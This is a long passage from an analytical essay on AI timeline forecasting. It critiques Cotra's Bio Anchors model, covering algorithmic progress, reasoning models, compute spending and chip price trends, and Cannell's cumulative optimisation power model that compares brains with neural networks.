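The steeper curve of the Transformer suggests a further explanation. The amount of compute a new method saves over an old one can depend on the standard of performance required. For the same two methods, the saving is 7.9-fold at a low standard and 29-fold at a higher one. Somebody who tracks a standard that was impressive in 2012 will therefore record less progress than somebody who tracks one that was impressive in 2023, even if both are watching the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that with only 10^16 FLOP to spend, the gain over the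 period might be as little as 20-fold. That is a halving of the compute required about every two and a half years, so Cotra's rate may have been about right for very small compute budgets.

Image recognition doesn't fit this pattern so well. Hernandez and Brown worried that their result would depend on the standard they chose, so they repeated the calculation for the higher accuracy of a later network, ResNet-50. The halving time was 17 months instead of 16. Two standards on one task can't rule out a difference on other tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that how fast the price of answering graduate-level science questions falls depends strongly on the chosen score.

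There is also evidence that algorithms matter less at the frontier than Alexander implies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance of leading models to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute, and only a 7.5-fold gain to algorithmic improvements that all developers shared. It finds the largest effects of technical progress among smaller models. Part of the conflict may come from how gains are attributed. When a method helps only at large scale, its benefit appears together with the extra compute, and a statistical model can attribute the gain to either one.

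### Reasoning models

Since 2024, AI companies have sold models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and the models do better when they use more computation to answer (test-time compute). METR's time horizons began to lengthen faster at about the same time. In 2026, people began to dispute whether reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

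On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls it a "kink", one of only two in the history of AI (the other was in the size of training runs, around 2010). He doesn't think it amounts to a new paradigm. It appeared in a quantity Cotra wasn't measuring, and he thinks it is too small to matter in a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude.

The LessWrong critic who attacked the averaging of the anchors disagrees. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times the compute of the one before, but the critic estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress still sped up, and the critic attributes much of the speedup to test-time compute. The critic concedes that test-time compute doesn't feel quite like the move to Transformers, but says it changed how ability grows with compute, the one thing Cotra was relying on. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL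 for Science* supports the critic on the importance of test-time compute. It reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from reinforcement learning and other work done after the initial training.

Alexander has the better case so far on size. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A tenfold increase is 1.8 years of progress at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Alexander attributes to Cotra. That matters a good deal for a forecast of 2027 but very little for choosing between 2040 and 2060. The estimate covers only the first such models, however, and companies publish too little about later ones for anyone to estimate the gains since then.

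Whether Yudkowsky predicted the shift to reasoning models depends on which of his statements one reads. These models use computing power differently from the way Cotra described, since much of it goes into answering. But they are also large Transformers that developers first train to predict text, and he had expected such systems to level off not far beyond GPT-3. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes in the dominant paradigm between 2018 and 2026, the latest of which includes reasoning models. If changes of that size are enough to vindicate him, they are common, and researchers have still been able to express several of them in effective compute. His objection requires a change that they can't express that way, and reasoning models don't seem to be one.

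A commenter who defended Cotra against the critic argued that test-time compute can't alter the long-run trend because it gets too expensive. The commenter said it gave the field about two years of progress almost free, but that pushing it further soon costs more than hiring people, except in narrow areas. Test results give this some support. On mathematics tests, a model's score tends to rise by a fixed number of points each time the length of its reasoning is multiplied by the same factor. If ten times as much reasoning adds ten points, adding 30 points takes a thousand times as much. The user pays for that reasoning with every question, whereas a developer pays for training only once and can spread the cost over all the model's users.

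The commenter's argument is strongest for a fixed model at today's prices, but prices have been falling quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a fall, for open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, of about 3.2-fold a year from better algorithms and 1.3-fold from better hardware, or roughly 4.2-fold together. If that continued, an answer that now costs a thousand times too much would become affordable in about five years.

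## Spending growth, chip prices and adjustable inputs

Better algorithms provide only a small part of the growth in Cotra's model during the 2020s. Her average growth in effective compute, 3.6 times a year, breaks down roughly as

3.6 ≈ 2.1 (larger budgets) × 1.3 (cheaper computation) × 1.3 (better algorithms)

In orders of magnitude, that is 0.32, 0.12 and 0.11 a year, so budgets supply nearly 60% of the total.

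### The assumed path for budgets and prices

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, but she argued that unreleased commercial models probably cost two to eight times as much as public ones. According to the reconstruction in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she projected later years by estimating how much a company would spend on a whole project if it saw a chance to build a transformative model, and what share of that would go to the final training run. Her estimates implied that the cost of one run would double every two years, reaching $5.7 billion in 2030 and $180 billion in 2040. Soon afterwards it would reach her ceiling of 1% of American GDP.

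The same post calls that ceiling an upper bound rather than a median, because governments might never launch another Manhattan or Apollo project, and a company could spend 1% of GDP on one run only if wealth became very concentrated. Another reader thought the ceiling might be too low, since the relevant economy for a multinational company might be the world's. But that adds at most two or three doublings, or four to six years.

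Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation would keep halving every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 10^24 FLOP, her assumed limit, in the late 2070s. She expected new technologies such as optical computing to keep prices falling, but warned that her price forecasts were unreliable after 2040. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* disputes the price forecast and notes that she said she spent relatively little time on it.

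A commenter on that post pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A leading factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, when world GDP was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost 1% of world GDP in the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080, almost exactly when Cotra's price trend reaches its limit. So the second half of her price trend requires either a cheaper way to make chips or a world economy that grows much faster than it has.

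### Budgets and prices in 2026

People often compare Cotra's spending figures with the enormous sums that companies now invest in AI, but she was forecasting the cost of one training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives figures for the larger totals:

| What the money pays for | Amount | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| One training run in 2026, on Cotra's path | $1.4 billion | 0.004% |
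| All of OpenAI's compute in 2026 | $50 billion | 0.15% |
| One training run at Cotra's ceiling | about $330 billion | 1% |
| All AI chips and data centres, yearly rate in 2026 | nearly $1 trillion | 3% |

The $50 billion comes from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and is about three times what the company spent in 2025. It covers experiments and answering users' questions as well as training. The trillion covers data centres that many companies will use for years, partly for tasks such as choosing which posts to show people on Instagram. The 3% figure therefore does not show that spending has already passed Cotra's ceiling of 1%.

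The cost of the largest single run is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI has little data on the biggest closed models after early 2025. It estimated that GPT-4, trained in 2022, cost about $50 million. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that physical training compute has been growing 3.6 times a year, and chips get about 1.3 times more cost-effective each year, so the cost of a run should grow about 2.8 times a year. Starting from GPT-4's $50 million, a run would cost $1.1 billion in 2025 and about $3 billion in 2026. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that Cotra's $1 billion was a good forecast and that budgets have since grown faster than she assumed.

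Cotra also estimated the rate of chip improvement well. She assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which means 32% more computation per dollar each year. Epoch AI gives the historical rate as about 30%. Her starting level of computation per dollar looks too pessimistic. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* extrapolates an Epoch AI estimate for the best chips to about 6×10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, 15 times her figure. Cotra assumed that training uses only about a third of a chip's capacity. If the Epoch AI estimate doesn't include that adjustment, the difference shrinks to a factor of five, which is still about six years of progress at her rate.

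Some of the difference probably comes from which kind of arithmetic people count. Hobbhahn, who wanted the model to include more algorithmic progress, originally thought Cotra was too optimistic about chips. He changed his mind in 2023 because he had been counting high-precision arithmetic, whereas AI developers use less precise numbers and circuits designed for them. Chip prices can also rise temporarily. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a graphics chip rose about 30% in 2026 because demand exceeded supply, which is enough to cancel a year's technical progress for anyone who rents.

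### How far the date moves

The simplified formula gives 2037 for the rough medium-horizon figure of 10^33 FLOP. The table shows how changing the inputs moves that date, with spending starting from GPT-3's $4.6 million and the other growth rates as above.

| Assumption | Year in which 10^33 FLOP is affordable |
|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.1 times a year, no ceiling | 2037 |
| Spending doubles twice as often, no ceiling | 2031 |
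| Requirement ten times lower or higher, no ceiling | 2035 or 2039 |
| Ceiling of 1% of American GDP | 2040 |
| Same ceiling, spending doubles twice as often | 2040 |
| Same ceiling, requirement ten times lower or higher | 2036 or 2044 |
| Spending stops for good at $100 billion a run | 2042 |
| Spending stops for good at $10 billion a run | 2046 |
| Spending stops for good at $1 billion a run | 2051 |

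Doubling the growth of spending does not bring the date forward once the ceiling applies. The budget reaches the ceiling in 2027 instead of 2035, but 10^33 FLOP is still too expensive in either year. From 2035 the budget is the same with either rate of growth, so the date depends on how quickly chips and algorithms improve. Without the ceiling, faster growth would bring the date forward by six years, but the training run of 2031 would cost about $43 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year.

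Faster spending growth matters if the compute requirement is low enough to meet before spending reaches its ceiling. For a requirement of 10^29 FLOP, it moves the date from 2030 to 2026, when the training run would cost about $50 billion.

Once budgets reach the ceiling, an error of one order of magnitude in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by about four years instead of 1.8. With the threefold yearly algorithmic progress that Alexander cites, the shift would be only about 1.7 years even with flat budgets, provided algorithms kept improving that fast without a rapid increase in compute.

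### Why spending growth has to slow

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. A company can sustain faster growth than the world total only while its share rises. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total.

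Epoch AI calculates that, even allowing for better chips, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year to keep the total growing fourfold a year. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and exactly doubles each year, it reaches $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, more than the gross world product of 2026. Borrowing could postpone the problem briefly, but the large cloud companies are already spending most of their operating profits on AI. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. That acceleration is close to Cotra's definition of transformative AI, so forecasters can't assume it when estimating whether transformative AI will arrive.

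Progress can continue even if spending growth slows. Companies that spent the same amount every year would still add to their stock of chips for several years, and each new chip would be better than the last.

Spending growth matters to a forecast mainly because it changes the chance of transformative AI in each year. One defender of Bio Anchors summarised its distribution as about 5% for every order of magnitude of compute. Alexander puts recent growth at 10.7 times a year, or about one order of magnitude, so each year gets about 5%. If budgets stop growing, growth falls to 3.9 times a year, from cheaper chips and a threefold gain from algorithms, and the yearly chance falls to 3%. With Cotra's slower algorithmic progress, it falls to a little over 1%. Someone who expects the spending boom to end around 2030 should therefore put unusually high probability on the years before then and less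 on each year afterwards. They could have a high chance for 2030 and still give a substantial chance to the second half of the century.

### Nostalgebraist on Moore's law

In 2022 Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is strictly about the number of transistors on a chip, but here it means that computation keeps getting cheaper. If it gets cheap enough, people will eventually be able to afford any of the anchors, even a repeat of evolution, so the biology hardly matters. Varying how far the price falls gives these results:

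| Total improvement in FLOP per dollar | Chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 900-fold | 52% |
| About 90,000-fold | 66% |
| About 9 million-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 78% |
| Unlimited | 88% |

The 34% comes from bigger budgets and better algorithms alone. Cotra's spending ceiling for 2100 is about $2 trillion, which buys 2×10^29 FLOP at the 2020 price. She also assumed that better algorithms would reduce the compute requirement by two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Together, these cover most of the lifetime anchor's distribution and a good part of the short-horizon anchor's. The last row is below 100% mainly because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that no anchor is enough.

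One later critic misread these figures and called the model's output nonsense. The critic thought a further sixfold improvement, on top of 144-fold from conventional chips, raised the probability from 34% to 52%. In fact the 34% assumes no improvement, so the 18-point rise comes from the combined improvement of nearly three orders of magnitude. The critic corrected the error. The probability rises by about six points per order of magnitude, as expected from a model that spreads its probability over more than 20 orders of magnitude.

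Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that he never entirely understood the objection. He grants that the forecast assumes Moore's law lasts long enough, but says it also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth first. He argues that the model is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. He adds that people seem on track to build AGI before Moore's law fails, in which case its failure won't have mattered much.

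The meteor is a poor comparison. Nobody expects one this century, whereas plenty of people who know about chips expect the price of computation to stop falling at some point. The table shows that such a stop could more than halve the probability for 2100. Nostalgebraist is right that anyone who quotes the 78% is relying heavily on a guess about chips in the 2060s and 2070s. Cotra was not a semiconductor expert, though physical limits and the past trend restrict how wrong she could be.

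The objection is much weaker for earlier dates, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy. If prices had stopped falling in 2025, a project in 2035 would have 1.2 orders of magnitude less compute, which would lower the probability of transformative AI by about six percentage points. That is a substantial part of the 15% that Cotra gave for 2036, but the halt in prices would delay the medium-horizon date by only a few years.

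Alexander also credits Nostalgebraist for an aside, which pointed out that the 34% depends on Cotra's thinly researched forecast of algorithmic progress and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". That forecast turned out to be the input that mattered most. Alexander calls the critique "spiritually correct" because Nostalgebraist noticed that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses, despite concentrating on the wrong one.

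### Single numbers where there should be ranges

Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) gives a more technical version of this complaint. Cotra put a wide distribution on the compute requirement, but used a single figure for how fast prices halve and, for each anchor, a single figure for how fast algorithms improve. Hobbhahn thinks both should be "distributions that change over time", and that without them the model is overconfident. In his table, his best-guess version of the model has a median of 2036, while his personal forecast has a median of 2041. He widened the personal forecast by hand to cover what the model leaves out.

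A forecast's error grows faster when the assumed growth rate is consistently too high or too low than when growth varies randomly around it. Suppose growth is typically off by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. If each year's error is independent, the errors partly cancel, and after ten years the forecast is typically off by √10 × 0.2, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude. If the error is in the same direction every year, the forecast is off by 2 orders of magnitude. Most of the risk comes from the second kind of error, which a forecaster can't see in a graph of past fluctuations.

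But even this wouldn't have made Cotra's distribution much wider. The medians of her six anchors, with her weights, have a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude. Combining that with an independent error of 2 gives

√(3.5² + 2²) ≈ 4.0

or about 15% more. So Hobbhahn is right that the model was overconfident, but the effect is modest, because the uncertainty about the requirement is already so large.

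Cotra's actual error was much bigger than 0.2. She expected 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and Alexander reports 1.03, a difference of nearly five orders of magnitude over a decade. Using a distribution would have helped her anticipate this only if it had included algorithms that improve threefold a year, and the range of her own figures, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, did not. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. It probably would have, and she might then have spent more time on it, which seems more useful than a slightly wider range.

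### Kokotajlo's median of 2030

Kokotajlo, who had argued with Cannell about horizon length, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet soon after it came out, changing each input to what he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. A comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, evidently his, goes further. It maintains that one gets about 2030 by changing only the distribution for the compute requirement and leaving all of Cotra's other inputs alone. Other people have put their own numbers into the same model:

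| Whose inputs | Main changes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasters | Slower growth in spending, slower fall in chip prices | about 2090 |
| Cotra, 2020 | None | about 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | Smaller model, faster algorithms, less weight on evolution and the genome | about 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive version | The same, taken further | about 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | Lower compute requirement | about 2030 |

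Yudkowsky took this as a reason to give up on the method. He asked Kokotajlo, if "Biological Anchoring" can support 2030 as easily as 2050, why not admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters afterwards? Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, not the reverse, but he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe and that intuition is central to his own work.

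Defenders of the model consider its flexibility a strength. Kokotajlo has argued that it assumes very little. Someone who thinks data will hold AI back, for example, can enter a higher compute requirement and a slower rate of improvement. People who disagree about the date can then see which number they disagree about.

We can test that by working out the compute requirement implied by Kokotajlo's median of 2030. On Cotra's path, a project in 2030 can spend $5.7 billion at 1.6×10^18 FLOP per dollar, which buys about 9×10^27 FLOP. Ten years of algorithmic progress at her assumed rate multiply that by between 10 and 30. A median of 2030 therefore needs a median requirement of roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, about ten times her lifetime anchor and a hundredth of her short-horizon one. Her medium-horizon requirement was over five orders of magnitude higher. So the defenders are right that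 the model turns a vague disagreement about dates into a definite one about whether 10^29 FLOP would be enough, and the arguments about brain size and horizon length all bear on that question.

The growth inputs are easy to check. In 2022, the median tournament forecaster expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million, and GPT-4 had already cost about half that. Nobody can now use those inputs to defend a median of 2090. The critics' charge that the model can produce any date is false for this half of it, because the evidence has ruled out many of the possible inputs.

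It is much closer to the truth for the requirement, which nobody can measure until somebody has built transformative AI. Until then, the evidence can only show that some amount wasn't enough. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, it passed 10^29 FLOP in about the middle of 2025. With the correct growth rate, then, a median requirement of 10^29 would have given a median date of 2025 and not 2030. The economy was not growing ten times faster in 2026. That doesn't refute Kokotajlo, since half of his probability was above the median, but it counts somewhat against a requirement that low. (The growth figure is itself uncertain, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much.)

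Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3×10^34 FLOP, combined with the same growth of 10.7 times a year, gives about 2031. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's growth figures into a successor to Cotra's model. A low requirement with slow growth therefore gives nearly the same year as a high requirement with fast growth. If transformative AI did arrive in 2030, the date alone wouldn't show whether Kokotajlo had been right about the requirement or only about the year. If it doesn't arrive by then, each further tenfold increase in effective compute will rule out only about 5% of the original distribution.

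## Cumulative optimisation power

Nobody can yet measure the compute that transformative AI needs, but people can estimate how much computation existing brains and neural networks used to learn what they can do. In 2022 Cannell published a forecasting model based on such estimates. He argued that the best guide to the future is a simple model that retrodicts the past well, and that a single quantity, which he calls cumulative optimisation power (P), retrodicts most of it.

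### What P measures

P = C × T

C is the number of operations in one step of learning, and T is the number of steps over the whole learning period. For a network, P is the training compute. For an animal, P is roughly the number of operations its synapses perform while it grows up.

Cannell asks readers to imagine a committee of experts ranking a long list of brains and networks by intelligence. The experts might disagree about whether a dolphin ranks above a crow, but they would all place a person above a roundworm. He claims that P would explain much more of their ranking than any other equally simple measure. His reason is that evolution selects against brains that waste energy and the market penalises companies that waste computation, so large amounts of either should usually produce some ability.

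The claim holds only if the network's design and learning method are reasonably flexible and efficient, and its capacity, N, roughly matches the amount of data it learns from, D, with both measured in bits. If N is too small, the network can't retain what it could learn from the data, and if D is too small, much of the network's capacity goes unused.

For the human figure, Cannell starts with 2×10^14 synapses that fire about once a second, which gives roughly 10^14 operations per second. A brain does almost no work at a silent synapse, whereas most networks in 2022 computed every connection at every step. He therefore treats the brain as equivalent to an ordinary network running at about 10^16 FLOP/s. Learning until about the age of 30 takes 10^9 seconds, so

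P = 10^16 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^25 FLOP

The conversion for silent synapses matters a great deal. Without it the human figure would be 10^23, which is less than GPT-3's training compute.

Cannell calculates P for other animals by multiplying the number of synapses by 100 operations per second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A honey bee has 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, or 12 days, so its P is 10^17. A selection from his table follows.

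| System | P (operations) | Capacity N (bits) | Data D (bits) | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | 10^5 | 10^8 | Live as a worm |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^10 | 10^12 | Control a small flying body |
| Lizard | 10^19 | 10^11 | 10^13 | Control a larger body |
| Cat | 2×10^21 | 10^13 | 10^13 | Ambush, play, explore |
| Raven | 2×10^22 | 2×10^13 | 10^14 | Use tools, plan |
| GPT-3 | 3×10^23 | 3×10^12 | 5×10^12 | Many language tasks |
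| Human | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^16 | General intelligence |
| Ethereum mining | 5×10^28 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The last row shows why computation alone isn't enough. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency, and until September 2022 people earned its coins by using graphics cards to make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. Cannell estimates that this equalled about three million high-end cards running for five years. Those cards could have performed 5×10^28 FLOP, or 5,000 times his figure for a person. But the cards weren't learning from any data, so the computation produced no ability.

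Ethereum is an easy case because N and D are both zero. A network that learns badly is harder to classify because the formula has no term for the quality of the learning method. Someone applying the formula has to decide whether the method is efficient enough for P to count.

### From the table to a date

Cannell took two trends from a published survey of training compute, one for ordinary AI systems and one for the largest projects. He extended both into the future, allowing for slower progress in chips, and marked where they reached the P of four animals.

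| Brain | When AI should match it |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | mid-1990s |
| Honey bee | 2012–2016 |
| Raven | 2016–2024 |
| Human | 2026–2032 |

He drew each brain as a band about one order of magnitude wide, to allow for uncertainty. Most of the probability of matching a brain falls between the year when the first projects enter its band and the year when most large projects have passed it. A project below the band has almost no chance of matching the brain. The chance keeps rising above the band, but any single project may still fail because its design or training isn't general enough. He expected specialised systems sooner, with human-level vision or language around 2024, give or take three years.

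From this Cannell estimated a 75% chance of AGI by 2032, after a rough allowance for ways the model might be wrong. He also checked whether the chip industry could grow fast enough. If AGI did half of American jobs and each job needed one high-end chip, the country would need about 60 million chips and would have to replace them every two years. That would bring the chipmaker Nvidia about $300 billion a year. Its data-centre sales in 2022 were about $10 billion and growing by 80% a year, which would take them to $300 billion in about 2028. Cannell called the agreement with his other forecast a coincidence. The calculation does not test whether 10^25 FLOP is the right amount.

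### Three ways the trend could break

Cannell considered three "defeaters". The first was a sudden end to Moore's law, but he thought chips were already good enough. Nvidia's H100, which was about to go on sale, could perform up to 3.6×10^15 low-precision operations per second. He calculated that fewer than 1,000 of them could reach 10^25 operations in a year, for a few tens of millions of dollars. His price estimate was good, since GPT-4 went past 10^25 FLOP for about $50 million.

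Cannell also argued that Moore's law was ending because chips were approaching the same physical limits that constrain the brain, so parity with the brain was near. Kokotajlo was unconvinced because he thought most people with long timelines believe the brain has better algorithms, rather than more efficient hardware. Cannell answered that some people do think the brain has far more computing power than a chip, but he agreed there was also a software gap. He expected hardware to reach parity first and software to catch up.

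Companies might also have preferred narrow AI. Cannell thought general systems could carry legal and political risks, and that the public might come to see their work as slavery if they seemed human enough. He found this argument fairly persuasive in the short term but expected such a preference to delay AGI by years, not decades. In practice, the leading companies have built their businesses on general-purpose models.

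The remaining possibility was that the human brain has some special design that scaling won't reproduce, much like the "special sauce" that worried Lin. Cannell thinks it is an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer, a view he takes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. He gives several reasons:

- The major parts of the human brain, such as the neocortex and the cerebellum, do similar work in other mammals.
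- Early humans emerged over about a million years, or 100,000 generations, which seems too short for evolution to produce a major new design.
- If there were such a design, neuroscientists would probably have found it by now.
- People once thought that planning, pattern recognition and language each depended on something special in the brain, but computers learned to do all of them largely through more computation.

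He still has to explain why only humans developed advanced technology. He argues that early humans crossed a threshold at which they could pass on inventions reliably, and culture then accumulated. Unlike other animals, people can learn through language from earlier generations as well as from their own lives. A human brain takes in only about 10^16 bits, but for an educated person these include a condensed version of what a whole civilisation has recorded.

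That account is plausible, but it relies heavily on something P leaves out. Someone who grew up without language would have nearly the same P as an engineer but could do far less. The account is still encouraging for AI, because developers can train a model directly on the written record.

Large animals are a further test. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but most of those are in the cerebellum and have few synapses each. The elephant's cortex has only a third as many neurons as a human's, so Cannell's formula gives a sensible answer. The long-finned pilot whale is more awkward, with 3.7×10^10 cortical neurons to a human's 1.5×10^10. It matures about 50% faster. If its neurons have as many synapses as human ones, its P relative to a person's is

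(3.7 / 1.5) / 1.5 ≈ 1.6

A pilot whale should then be at least as intelligent as a person. Cannell suggests that the open ocean is a poor place to learn, with few opportunities to use tools. He may be right, but this explanation also depends on the quality of the data, not on P.

### How it differs from Bio Anchors

Cannell's model is close to Cotra's with nearly all the weight on the human-lifetime anchor, to which she gave only 5%. His estimate of the brain's computing speed is ten times hers, but he adds no penalty for machines learning less efficiently than children, so his compute requirement is a thousand times lower than her final median of 10^28 FLOP. He also applies no multiplier for horizon length, a concept he rejects.

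The penalty is missing partly because Cannell counts data differently. Cotra judged GPT-3 a slow learner by the amount of text it was trained on, whereas Cannell counts everything a person's senses take in. By his figures a person receives 10^16 bits by the age of 30, about 2,000 times as much as GPT-3 did, so GPT-3 no longer looks inefficient. But he gets the 10^16 by multiplying the 10^7 bits per second that come through the eyes by 10^9 seconds. People who are blind from birth receive only a small fraction of that and are no less intelligent. Most of those bits therefore can't be essential to general intelligence, and Cotra's case for some penalty still holds.

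Cannell also does not lower his requirement each year to account for better algorithms. He keeps it at 10^25. He thinks hardware is the main constraint, and that new algorithms follow from having enough compute to test them.

The main attraction of Cannell's model is that it seems to have more evidence behind it. Cotra's lifetime anchor uses one brain, while Cannell lists eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks. He saw this as an improvement on both Moravec's similar forecast and Bio Anchors.

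### How much the examples prove

Cannell uses only seventeen examples, and he chose them himself. He says he picked them "semi-randomly", by importance and before doing any calculations. He also says that hundreds more would give the same result, but he didn't add them.

The six whole brains in Cannell's table come out in the expected order, but ranking them by capacity alone gives the same order, since animals with larger brains also tend to take longer to grow up. This order therefore isn't evidence that P is a better measure than size. Most of the difference between the figures for the cat and the raven comes from learning time. The raven has less than twice as many synapses as the cat, but Cannell counts about three years of learning for the raven and only eight months for the cat. Cats keep learning after eight months, and if he had counted three years for both, their figures would be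 nearly equal.

The artificial networks are better evidence against size as a predictor of capability. By Cannell's count, before adjusting for shared connections, a digit-reading network from 2010 has about twice AlphaGo's capacity, but AlphaGo has five million times its P. Most of the networks do unrelated things, though, and Cannell admits that comparing them directly is mostly meaningless. That leaves only a few comparisons, such as the one between three vision systems of increasing quality.

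Cannell relies most on comparisons between networks and brain areas that do similar work. The image model CLIP has a P of 10^21, the same as the visual cortex of an owl monkey, and he places its ability between the monkey's and a person's. For language, he cites brain-scanning studies which found that language models and the human language areas represent text in similar ways. On some tests, a model's internal activity predicted all the explainable variation in the brain's. This is good evidence that the two learn similar things, but it doesn't show that they are equally able. His P for the language areas is also simply a tenth of his figure for the whole brain.

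The match between capacity and data is also loose, though Cannell called it "shockingly good". In his table, the data exceeds the capacity a thousandfold for the roundworm and a hundredfold for the bee, and equals it for the cat. Kokotajlo found the idea of measuring data in bits interesting, but wanted to see a graph before accepting that the fit was so close.

The ranking by ability depends on judgement. One commenter thought that Gato, a DeepMind model trained on hundreds of different tasks, was less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell, who deliberately ranked it without looking up its training compute, put it closer to a raven. In his table, a raven has 2,000 times the P of a lizard. If two informed people can disagree that much about one system, such rankings can't test the formula very precisely.

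Cannell thought his brain figures were accurate to about a factor of ten. An error of that size rarely changes the ranking in the table, which covers 14 orders of magnitude. It wouldn't move the forecast date much either, because the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years.

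Leaving out algorithmic progress is a larger problem. P gives the same weight to a FLOP from 2012 as to one from 2023, though Gundlach and colleagues calculated that language models became 3,360 times more efficient between those years. That is 3.5 orders of magnitude, or five years of growth in compute. An error of that size is too large for a forecast with a six-year window, even if it is acceptable in a ranking of worms, bees and people.

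### The Minecraft agent and the cat

The sharpest exchange about a single example was about VPT, an agent that OpenAI trained on 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft and then with reinforcement learning. Its P is 5×10^22, between a raven's and GPT-3's. Cannell had written that VPT played as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that this "seems wildly false".

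Shah helped organise a Minecraft competition in which entrants could start from VPT and train it further. He argued that if VPT played as well as people, it would already have all the skills the competition's tasks required, and somebody would almost certainly win the special award. Cannell read the rules and put the chance of a win at only 20%. He accepted that his statement was wrong and noted that it also contradicted his own model, because VPT's P was far below a human's. He instead claimed that VPT could craft diamond tools, which takes a long sequence of steps.

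After the correction, Cannell and Shah still disagreed about how VPT compares with an animal. Cannell placed it between a cat and a raven, while Shah rated it "well below cat-level". Cannell imagined developers building a realistic game about being a cat and collecting video from cameras on real cats. He thought a model trained with VPT's method could learn to play such a game well with perhaps ten times the compute, and doubted that a cat's brain connected to Minecraft could ever make diamond tools. Shah thought that a game would be much less varied than the real world, and that VPT might only have memorised the strategies people use most often. Cannell answered that many house cats see little of the world beyond one house.

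Cannell and Shah disagreed partly about which of a cat's abilities to count. Cannell compared VPT with the cat's cortex and left out the older parts of the brain that control walking and jumping. Shah had been thinking of the whole cat, and said that Cannell's ranking made more sense if one excluded abilities the cat doesn't learn. The choice affects the forecast because employers want a worker that can cope with an unfamiliar environment. If a cat's built-in abilities help it do that, a model that matches only the cat's learned abilities is less useful than the comparison suggests.

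Because of these disputes, Kokotajlo thought Cannell's model retrodicted the past only about as well as Bio Anchors. The model's predictions of when bee-level and raven-level AI would arrive count as successes only for people who agree that such AI had arrived, and Kokotajlo wasn't sure he agreed.

### After 10^25 FLOP

The human figure has since become testable. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI trained it in 2022, the year of Cannell's post. Other companies soon followed, and in 2025 xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Grok 4's training run is the largest known.

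| Model | Year of announcement | Training compute | Multiple of Cannell's human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1×10^25 FLOP | 2 |
| Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0×10^25 FLOP | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0×10^25 FLOP | 5 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6×10^26 FLOP | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5×10^26 FLOP | 50 |

Epoch AI estimated these figures, except the one for Inflection-2, which its developer published. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their newest models, so some developer may well have exceeded Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 by late 2026.

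Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does can no longer explain much of a shortfall in AI capability. The top of Carlsmith's range was 10^17 FLOP/s, or 10^26 FLOP over a billion seconds. Training Grok 4 used five times that. If P were enough by itself, the leading models should be at least as capable as people in general.

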